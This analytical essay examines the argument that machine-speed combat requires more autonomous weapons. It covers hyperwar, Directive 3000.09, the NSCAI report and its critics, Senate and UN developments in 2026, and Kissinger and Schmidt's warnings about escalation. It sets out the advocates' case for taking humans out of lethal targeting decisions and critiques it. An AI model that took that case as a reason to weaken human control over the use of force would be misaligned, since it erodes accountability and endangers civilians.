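# The argument that machine-speed warfare requires more autonomous weapons

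## The machine-speed argument and its origin in "hyperwar"

The machine-speed argument is that combat is becoming too fast for people to approve each action, so armed forces must let machines make more of the decisions, including some decisions to attack. Some American generals, defence officials and technology executives have made this argument since the mid-2010s. It mainly concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, presented its boldest form in 2017 under the name "hyperwar". A commission created by Congress, a book co-written by Henry Kissinger and a Pentagon drone programme later adopted parts of it, each with changes.

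Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. In combat, the side that decides and acts faster tends to win.
2. Machines can decide faster than people.
3. Rival armed forces will let their machines decide.
4. Therefore a force that keeps a person in every decision will lose to one that does not.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions, which advocates often leave unstated. The first is that human decisions are what delays the action. If the ammunition truck is an hour away, cutting five seconds from an approval changes very little. The second is that the machine decides well enough for the gain in speed to outweigh the harm from its mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about how many military tasks satisfy both assumptions; hardly anyone disputes that a computer reacts faster than a person.

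### The loop and the person's place in it

The first premise goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or OODA loop. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre and flies it. The manoeuvre changes the situation and the cycle starts again. If one pilot completes the cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a position that no longer exists, and falls further behind each time. Boyd put great weight on orientation, which means making sense of the situation. A side that misreads the situation and acts quickly only makes its mistakes sooner. Advocates of machine speed tend to treat the loop as purely a matter of speed, which is a narrower idea than Boyd's.

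A person can stand in three positions relative to this loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, while a person out of the loop can do neither once the system is launched. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the Pentagon's own categories. Under those categories, a weapon counts as "semi-autonomous", with a human in the loop, if it attacks only the individual targets "or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so one approval can cover many targets. People who argue about autonomous weapons often mix up the categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) repeatedly points out.

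The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its core rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that what is "appropriate" can differ from one weapon or setting to the next, and that "judgment" means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though many news reports have said it does. Three senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

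The part of the directive most relevant to the machine-speed argument exempts a system from senior review if an operator supervises it, if it fires only at objects such as missiles or drones, and if it defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons. The exemption is consistent with long-standing practice. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically. The Aegis combat system on American warships and the Patriot air-defence battery also have automatic modes, in which the crew watch and can intervene. American forces therefore accepted the argument's conclusion decades ago for the cases where seconds matter most, and the open question is how much more widely it applies.

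The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. By late that month the government had still not published a new version, according to Tan (2026), who relayed a *Washington Post* report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

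### How much time a person has

The time a defender has to respond varies widely. It is roughly the distance at which the defender first sees the threat, divided by the threat's speed.

A missile that flies at 1 km per second and appears on radar at 20 km arrives 20 seconds later. If the crew want to hit it at least 5 km away, using an interceptor that also averages 1 km per second, they must launch within 10 seconds of first detection, because the missile reaches the 5 km mark after 15 seconds and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. A trained person who is already watching the screen might manage that, but someone who has to ask a superior will not.

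A drone flying at 100 km/h takes three minutes to reach a defender who sees it 5 km away. That is enough time to look at a camera image, check for friendly aircraft nearby, and decide whether to fire.

This margin can disappear when many drones attack at once. If fifty such drones arrive within 30 seconds of one another, a single operator who deals with each as it arrives has 0.6 seconds per drone. Starting when the first drone appears at 5 km, three minutes out, raises that to 3.6 seconds. If each check takes ten seconds, seventeen operators could clear the whole raid in its last half-minute, provided that they divided it among themselves perfectly. The easiest remedy is to have the operator make one decision about the whole group. With three minutes' warning, an operator can judge that everything in the formation is hostile and approve fire on all of it. The Pentagon's definitions would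 still count this as having a human in the loop, as long as the weapon attacked only that group.

Attack is different because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. A commander who plans to destroy a bridge or a parked radar can take an hour to decide and lose nothing. Time is short when the target moves or hides. Electronic warfare provides a separate, serious reason for autonomy, since a drone that loses its radio link must either act alone or fail. But that reason concerns communications and would apply equally in a slow war.

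The need for autonomy therefore depends on the task. It is almost absolute for a ship under missile attack, while in a drone raid it depends on staffing and procedure. Decision speed hardly matters for most planned strikes.

### From the third offset to hyperwar

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was a powerful advocate of the premise about rivals and the main promoter of the "third offset strategy". In Pentagon vocabulary, an offset is a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strengths. The first was battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second was precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. In December 2015, Work told a Washington think tank that Russia and China were catching up in guided weapons and that the next advantage would come from AI and autonomy (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015).

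Work was already speaking of a "new speed of war". His example was eastern Ukraine, where commanders had reported concentrated artillery fire within minutes of using their radios. People can easily respond within minutes, so the example supports faster targeting better than it supports removing the person. Work held that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except that under attack "at machine speeds" the United States would want a machine to protect it. Israel's Iron Dome already calculated where each incoming rocket would land and did not fire at those heading for open ground. Cyber defence and electronic warfare needed something similar. Aircraft used to bring unfamiliar signals back for engineers to study, whereas a learning system might find the countermeasure during the flight.

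Work then offered what he called a hypothesis, that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As support, he cited a prediction by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, of a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently. He also said that Soviet planners had intended their own network of sensors and missiles to be completely automatic. This is evidence of ambition, but it does not show that a rival had built such a force or that it would fight well. In other remarks from his time in office, reported by the Daily Herald, Work added that such regimes also had a political motive, because autonomous weapons would keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. He said of the United States, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision."

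So Work accepted the third premise but resisted the conclusion. He expected American troops working with machines to beat rivals who automated everything. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) quotes him at the Atlantic Council in May 2016 describing the whole strategy as "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". His favourite evidence was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers defeated both grandmasters and machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so a believer in machine speed could fairly cite chess against him.

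Allen and Husain went much further. Allen had commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, and Husain was founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, which sold AI software. Their article "On Hyperwar" appeared in July 2017 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, and ranked the coming change with cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg. *Hyperwar*, a book of essays by Husain, Allen and Work, the former deputy secretary, followed in 2018. In it, Husain and Allen define hyperwar as "a type of conflict where human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. People would supply broad, high-level inputs, and machines would plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions without further input.

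Husain and Allen expect several advantages from this, the first of which is greater command capacity. A person can make only so many decisions before needing rest, and an army can train only so many good officers, but software can be copied onto cheap hardware. They conclude that the supply of both tactical and strategic decision-making becomes in effect infinite.

Husain and Allen then turn to simultaneous action, probably the most interesting part of their case. A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger at one point for long enough and the enemy cannot reinforce that point in time. To arrange this, a staff has to find the point, estimate how quickly the enemy could respond under many contingencies, assign targets, and get every unit there together. They argue that machines could do all of this almost instantly, so that scattered drones would mass, strike and disperse before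 the defender had reacted, and then do it again elsewhere. Speed would let a force concentrate without first gathering in one place, where the enemy could see it and shell it.

Autonomous forces would also have simpler logistics. Robots need energy and ammunition but not food, and losing one does not require a medical evacuation. Husain and Allen contrast them with the remotely piloted drones of the time, which suffer from signal delay and jamming and whose pilots suffer from stress. A larger share of an autonomous force could therefore fight. Experience since then has partly supported the complaint about remote control. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single small attack drone in the war in Ukraine. But this is an argument for autonomy based on manpower,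 and it would hold even if speed did not matter.

Husain was more careful when a journalist questioned him in an August 2017 interview published by C4ISRNET. He still spoke of shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness" and of a weaker country fielding tireless software "pilots" that would reduce the American advantage in training. This supports the third premise better than Work's psychology of dictators does, since the side with fewer skilled people has the most to gain from replacing them. But he also said that choosing to start a war "rests with" humans, that commanders would continue to supply intent, and that pulling the trigger might still require a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future", particularly in low-intensity conflict or in peacetime. He thought the balance between human and machine control would help decide who won. Too much human control would give the enemy the tighter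 loop, while too little "too soon" would harm transparency and safety.

These limits bring Husain closer to Work than the definition of hyperwar would suggest, and that definition has since loosened. At a talk for a Pentagon programme in December 2021, according to a summary by the research firm NSI, Allen defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through new technologies. This wording no longer mentioned the absence of humans, although the same summary still described the time for a decision loop falling to near zero. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) still said that automation would eventually minimise human control over most decisions, and it called for safer and more explainable AI. The looser claim, that technology speeds up war, is close to a truism and does not by itself justify taking anyone out of the loop.

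Husain also had a business interest. Asked in 2017 what the government should fund first, he answered AI, and his list included natural language understanding and predictive maintenance, both areas in which SparkCognition sold products. This interest is a reason to examine the evidence for his argument closely, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### Fatigue, judgment and command

The book overstates its evidence for human weakness. Husain and Allen write that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied mental fatigue in detail and showed that a lack of glucose could make judges decide appeals incorrectly. Kahneman popularised that research, but Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso conducted it, publishing their study of about 1,100 rulings by Israeli parole judges in 2011. The share of favourable rulings began each session at around 65 per cent, fell towards zero, and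 jumped back after a meal break. The researchers did not measure glucose or assess whether the rulings were correct.

Other scholars soon disputed what the pattern meant, which makes the study a poor basis for a theory of war. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come at the end of a session, and these prisoners lose more often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect survived when they allowed for this. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that part of the drop could arise without fatigue if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break and favourable rulings take longer.

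Soldiers do get tired, and the argument doesn't need parole data to show it. The argument is weaker when it moves from "people tire" to "machines do not suffer from these limitations". Machines have their own limitations, and every copy of a program shares them. If a hundred copies receive the same misleading signal, they may well all make the same mistake, whereas a hundred tired officers will make different ones.

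In "Prediction and Judgment", published in *International Security* in 2022, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay challenge a more basic part of the argument. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blip is a missile. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgment about what matters and how much, such as how bad it would be to miss a missile compared with destroying an airliner. They argue that as prediction becomes easier, data and judgment become more valuable, which makes people more important in war.

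Their scheme sorts tasks by whether the data are good and whether the judgment is clear. Automation works when both conditions hold. When the data are good but the judgment is difficult, the task needs people and machines together. Clear judgment with bad data invites what they call premature automation, in which a machine pursues a well-defined goal based on a false picture of the world. When both are lacking, people have to decide. The missile in the timing example is suited to automation, since a fast object on course for the ship is easy to recognise and everyone aboard agrees on what to do about it. It is harder to tell whether a man standing beside a lorry near the front is a target, and a faster processor does not resolve that ambiguity.

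Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that the result would be quick. An enemy facing an AI-enabled force will try to corrupt its data and confuse its commanders, and the force will need more people and organisation to cope. Allen and Husain expect rapid campaigns and fewer support personnel, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay expect friction and controversy. This seems the strongest academic objection, because they accept that machines are fast but deny that speed settles the outcome.

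Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen make a more sweeping claim in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. They argue that command depends on abduction, which means inferring the most plausible explanation from limited evidence. Machine learning uses induction, generalising from many past examples, and they argue that more data or computing power cannot make it capable of abduction. They conclude that AI cannot solve the problem of command. They were writing in 2023 about narrow systems, and general-purpose models have since become far better at open-ended reasoning, so the claim now looks too strong as a permanent limit on machines. A more modest version still holds, which is that an army has little on which to test a machine commander before relying on it, because wars are few, each differs from the last, and enemies try to deceive each other. This is a strong objection to Husain and Allen's infinite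 supply of *strategic* decisions, but a much weaker one to Phalanx.

The argument remains influential despite these critics. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, argue that human operators cannot process the volume of data or make decisions at the tempo that future unmanned forces will demand. They also want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether rivals already field autonomous weapons. They write in one passage that nobody fields end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia is the closest, and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. The third premise is more plausible than it was in 2015, but still not settled.

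The advocates' best reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that people can exercise judgment in advance. A commander decides what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what rules, and the weapon then carries out that intent at machine speed. Advocates argue that this loses nothing essential, because a person still makes the decision, only earlier. American policy already reflects this reasoning, since Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons complete their attacks within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions.

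The reply is a good one for short, bounded tasks. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes in open sea knows fairly well what it may meet. The reply gets weaker as the time and the area grow, because more can happen that the commander did not foresee. If events move at machine speed, as the advocates claim, a battle can change completely in a few minutes, and intent set beforehand goes out of date sooner than it would in a slow war. Suppose a commander orders drones to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley for the next half-hour, and after ten minutes the crews begin to surrender. Under the directive, a weapon that can no longer keep to its commander's intentions should break off or obtain further input from the operator. To do either, it has to recognise that something has changed. To obtain input, it also needs a working radio link and an operator with time to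 reply, and advocates of autonomy expect both to be scarce.

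## The 2021 US commission and its case against a global ban

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report, which gave the fullest official version of the idea that people can exercise judgment in advance. Congress had created the commission in 2018 to advise on what AI would mean for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work as vice chair. The other thirteen members included several scientists and former officials, as well as Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business. All four companies sold computing services to the government or wanted to. The commissioners consulted civil society groups, but none of the commissioners came from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

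The report's executive summary accepts much of the machine-speed argument. It warned that AI would shrink decisions from minutes to seconds, and that people could not fend off drone swarms or missile attacks without help from machines. The fourth chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, is more guarded, and offers four judgments:

1. Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, provided that a human commander or operator authorises their use.
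2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are capable of ensuring that American weapons are safe and that American forces use them lawfully.
3. There is little evidence that rivals have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global prohibition.

The fourth judgment depends on the other three. If these weapons can be lawful, and the United States will follow the law while its rivals may not, then a ban would mostly restrain careful countries. A reader who doubts the Pentagon's procedures has much less reason to accept that conclusion.

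### Authorising an attack and letting it run

Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain. Telling a tank from a bus is mostly a matter of recognition, and NSCAI expected machines to become good at it. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is moral reasoning, which the commissioners reserved for a human commander. The weapon would then follow the commander's directions.

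The commission therefore argues that once a person authorises an attack on a target or group of targets, the later steps can run automatically and that person remains accountable for the result. How many steps can be automated depends on the uncertainty of the weapon's behaviour, the seriousness of the threat and the time available to act. A weapon that operates for a long time in a city may need fresh authorisation more often than an equivalent one under water or in space, where the surroundings are more predictable and there are fewer people. Where feasible and necessary, the commission says, designers should build in checkpoints at which the mission stops until a person has reviewed the system's status and authorised its next actions.

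The commissioners did not work out what this means for staffing, which is that delegation saves the least labour where most civilians live. The number of weapons one operator can handle is at most the time between checkpoints divided by the time each check takes. If a check takes 30 seconds, an operator can handle four drones over a city that each need a check every two minutes, or 240 underwater drones that each need one every two hours.

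The factors can also conflict. Nearby civilians are a reason for more checkpoints, but a fast threat leaves time for fewer, and a convoy under drone attack in a town faces both problems. The commissioners listed the factors without ranking them, so their theory doesn't show how to decide the case where machine speed matters most to the argument.

The scope of approval for a "group of targets" is also unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the approval still covers each tank from the original formation or lapsed when the formation broke up. The commission's logic seems to support a new checkpoint after a change that large. A loose reading of the approval would extend it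 from one formation to any tank in the district.

The commissioners rejected a rule that a person must explicitly approve every step of a lethal attack, calling it "neither realistic nor desirable". They argued that such a rule could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons and so cause more harm to civilians. This is plausible for a unit short of time or radio links, since it will still have ordinary artillery shells. But they cited no case of this happening, and hardly any critic proposes the rule they rejected. Campaigners ask for meaningful human control over the attack, and a person who picks the target for a laser-guided bomb already has that control.

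Accountability is a harder problem for the theory. In an endnote, the commissioners wrote that a commander is clearly accountable for a well-designed system that correctly carries out the commander's intent. For a system that does something else, they said only that states must design, test and use such weapons properly and have rules to ensure that individuals answer for them. Human Rights Watch had argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that criminal law would rarely reach a commander who could not have foreseen what the machine did, and that victims would struggle to sue the manufacturer. The commission did not show how a court could hold individuals responsible for a malfunction.

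Work put the humanitarian case more boldly at a public meeting of the commission in January 2021. He expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people and, according to Reuters, called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". *The Guardian*'s headline overstated this as a moral imperative to develop AI weapons. The best evidence in the commission's chapter is a study by Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA, which attributed about half of the civilian casualty incidents that US forces caused in Afghanistan to mistaken identification. Better recognition software might well reduce that share, but the same software could warn a human operator before the shot. Lewis's figure supports giving soldiers better recognition software, but by itself it is no reason to let weapons fire without their approval.

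### The Pentagon's procedures under test

The commission trusted the Pentagon because the department legally reviewed every new weapon, had lawyers working alongside commanders, and had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. Above all, the commission relied on Directive 3000.09, which requires testing and senior approvals. The chapter was generous in saying that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had "lauded" the American system of legal review. The passage it quotes only lists the United States among eight countries that had such a system and had shared its rules with the ICRC.

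The senior review had even less of a track record. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or any that was had received a waiver. So when the commissioners vouched for the procedure two years later, there was no public evidence that anyone had ever used it. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has remained "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a requirement that members of Congress have drafted to notify them of waivers.

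The dispute became public in 2026. In his June memorandum, which ordered the rewrite of the directive, President Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and that competitors used military AI with little regard for human oversight. The second complaint is close to the commission's third judgment. The White House also asked for weapons that are reliable and controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct them. But it allowed 90 days for the new directive and 120 days for standard testing methods, so the rules were due a month before the methods for checking whether a system meets them.

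Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of American troops and of civilians in allied countries, and that those countries might then restrict American access to bases. He added that an enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This is a military argument for slow testing, and it deserves an answer from anyone who thinks safeguards only slow the military down.

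A defence official replied, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the directive maintains this. The directive contains no such rule, since it allows autonomous weapons subject to review. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy, but he also wanted Congress to write the human role into law. His trust is reasonable, because the armed forces have an incentive to avoid unreliable weapons when their own soldiers have to stand near them.

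In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including some weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Officials acknowledged this, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). This weakens the commission's argument that good principles would reliably shape the weapons, though it does not prove a breach of Directive 3000.09.

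Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, calling a February contract dispute a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those limits. The inference goes too far, because a government can refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still have strict rules of its own. The dispute does show that outsiders have to take those rules on trust.

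The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the existing review process into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the requirements it would add. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. The text came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it.

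The committee accepted these weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In effect it adopted the commission's theory of human responsibility but doubted that a directive was enough to secure it. That doubt is reasonable, since a new administration can order a rewrite in 90 days. The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check performance under realistic conditions, but this legal duty is worth little if the office lacks the staff to carry it out. Liang notes that the department's own budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

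### The three grounds for rejecting a ban

NSCAI cited three pieces of evidence about rivals. Neither Russia nor China had published anything like Directive 3000.09, Russia had sent poorly performing robotic vehicles into combat in Syria, and a Chinese company advertised an exported drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The advertisement is weak evidence, and both countries may have unpublished rules, but the general suspicion of them was fair.

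In the same passage, the commissioners conceded that competition could press states to field untested systems and could favour designs that react faster, leaving less time for effective human oversight. Summaries of the report often omit this concession. The commissioners here treated the race for speed as a danger, whereas Allen and Husain had treated it mainly as an opportunity.

The commissioners' first objection to a ban was the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons. UN talks on these weapons had started in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and states still had no agreed definition. The commissioners doubted that anyone could draft one that was clear and did not "overly" constrain existing American capabilities. A broad definition would cover Phalanx and Patriot, for example.

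Critics answer that negotiators usually settle definitions during a negotiation, as they did with the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and that the Pentagon has had a workable definition since 2012. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report of those talks as significantly watered down, so the agreement may hide some disagreements. Still, the claim that states cannot agree on a definition is weaker than it was in 2021.

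The objection about verification has held up better. NSCAI argued that states have no feasible way to show each other that a weapon is or is not autonomous. Inspectors would need access to its code at short notice, and no state would allow that, because the code would expose the weapon's weaknesses. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission on its own, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to strike. An inspector looking at the drone could not tell whether its owner meant to leave that decision to an operator or to the drone, and the owner could change the practice later.

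Supporters of a treaty reply that some weapons treaties work without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. But few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, whereas many want autonomous drones. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban, which had no inspections. The commission itself was inconsistent about verification. It recommended seeking Russian and Chinese pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, while admitting that nobody could verify them. If an unverifiable pledge can be useful for nuclear weapons, the lack of verification cannot rule out every agreement on other weapons.

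Finally, the commissioners expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty. A treaty would then put pressure mainly on countries that obey the law, and could divide the United States from allies that signed. China's conduct gives the commissioners' doubts some support. In 2018 its diplomats backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could switch them off, so the ban would have applied to almost no weapons.

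Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, told Reuters in January 2021 that the commission's focus on competing with Russia and China "only serves to encourage arms races". Campaigners also argue that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon enough to restrain even states that have not joined, and they cite the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those precedents look weaker than they did in 2021. The United States has since sent both weapons to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A ban on a useful weapon seems hard to keep when a neighbour that never joined it threatens to invade.

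### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The commission argued against a general ban on autonomous weapons, but most of its critics want something narrower. In May 2021, two months after the commission's report, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It proposed binding rules for the rest that would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require supervision by people able to intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) similarly reports that most supporters of a treaty would prohibit systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. A 2021 article in *Just Security* also warned that the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous weapons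 endangers civilians.

This is closer to the commission's position than the dispute over a "ban" suggests. Both approaches base how much freedom a weapon should have on time, place and the presence of civilians. NSCAI was also open to agreements on specific technologies once states could verify them, and it recommended research into verification. One of its ideas was a weapon that keeps tamper-proof records of its operation, which foreign inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. The records in the Senate committee's draft would be for American use, but they are a step towards the same technology.

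The narrower treaty would still allow most of the defenses that the machine-speed argument calls for. Missiles and drones, the threats that leave a defender only seconds, are objects rather than people, and a ship's automatic gun firing at them in open water could satisfy the ICRC's limits. An army would have to give up drones that hunt soldiers on their own. That would be a real loss where jamming cuts the link to the operator, but people on foot do not move at machine speed. The proposal also has weaknesses, because "sufficiently" predictable is about as vague as "appropriate" human judgment, and a drone allowed to attack trucks would also kill their drivers.

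### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments spent most of the next five years deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. At UN talks in December 2021 they agreed only to continue discussions, not to open treaty negotiations, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported. By September 2026 a record number of states backed negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch.

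On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop these weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and activists blamed them for weakening the text. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

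The commission predicted that Russia would make promises and break them. So far Russia has declined to make any, and the United States also opposed a stronger text, so the talks have not shown whether Russia would honour a commitment. The commission's worry about allies has proved sounder. In 2021 it could write that no ally with a mutual defence agreement supported a treaty banning these weapons. Before the November meeting, Belgium, a NATO member, joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. If the two years produce nothing binding, those states could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as others did for mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would probably begin without Russia or the United States.

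## "The Age of AI" and the danger of escalation at machine speed

Eight months after the commission reported, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, published a more worried account of the same technology. He wrote *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021) with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. Most of the book is about AI and society, and one chapter deals with security. Schmidt and his co-authors accept that speed pushes armed forces to hand decisions to machines, but they mostly warn about the consequences, so the book is awkward to quote in favour of autonomous weapons.

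### Weapons that rivals cannot count

Cold War deterrence depended on each superpower being able to locate and count the other's silos, ships and warheads, and arms-control treaties let them check the totals. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a *Noema* essay on the book, Nathan Gardels contrasts this with networks that serve both civilian and military purposes and can launch attacks that nobody can trace. *The Age of AI* asks how a country could tell how much superiority it needs.

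An essay for the Hoover Institution, which sets out Kissinger's late thinking, explains why countries hide such weapons. A nuclear missile works just as well after its owner reveals it, and revealing it helps to deter attacks. A cyber weapon usually works only while the victim is unaware of it, so its owner keeps it secret and other countries have to guess what it can do. A cautious government will probably assume its rivals have powerful weapons and build its own to match. This problem is worse for software than for drones, which satellites can at least photograph. Schmidt later said that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security.

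Speed then adds the same pressure as in the hyperwar argument, because the enemy's machines may act before a human can complete an override. The Hoover essay predicts that countries will rely on AI about as much as they believe their rivals do. If so, suspicion alone is enough to make a country rely more on AI, since no government can see how much its rival has delegated.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher want governments to resist, or at least moderate, what they call "the drive toward automaticity". They accept automated defences, but not machines that outpace human decision-makers and take irreversible actions with strategic consequences. In a crisis, they want people to bear final responsibility for whether advanced weapons are used. They propose that rival leaders talk regularly and compare their doctrines, and that nuclear states check their command and early-warning systems against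 cyberattack. They also want the major AI powers to try to stop the technology spreading to dangerous users, through diplomacy and, if necessary, the threat of force. Their proposal most relevant to machine-speed warfare is that adversaries agree on ways of "maximizing decision time" when tension is high.

John Sutherlin (2023), reviewing *The Age of AI* for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, found the book poorly researched and short on insight. That criticism is fair for the arms-control steps, which describe what leaders should want but include little on how they would check on each other. Non-proliferation looks especially hard for a technology that anyone can copy cheaply. But the request for more decision time is better than it sounds, because wars do not speed up as fast as weapons do. The Hoover essay cites the historian Trevor Dupuy, who found that Napoleon's army advanced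 on Moscow at about 14 km a day in 1812 and Hitler's at about 10 km a day in 1941. Most decisions that could turn a skirmish into a major war can wait an hour if governments arrange their forces to allow it.

### Schmidt's "asymmetry of restraint"

By 2026 Schmidt was describing it as more or less settled that machines would be trusted with individual shots. In an interview with Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, he said that people would still play the central role in life-and-death decisions, but "on the loop" rather than always in it, and would not necessarily approve each shot. He compared this to how armies have always delegated down the chain of command. The comparison is somewhat weak because a lieutenant, unlike an autonomous weapon, can question an order and be tried in court afterwards.

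Schmidt gave two reasons for expecting this. One was jamming, which cuts the link between drone and operator. The other was what he called the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones need permission for every shot and the other side's do not, the cautious side's soldiers die and it risks losing. He doubted that democracies could resist that pressure for long. He presented this as a warning and gave the example of poison gas in the First World War. Governments had promised not to use it, but both sides did once one of them had started.

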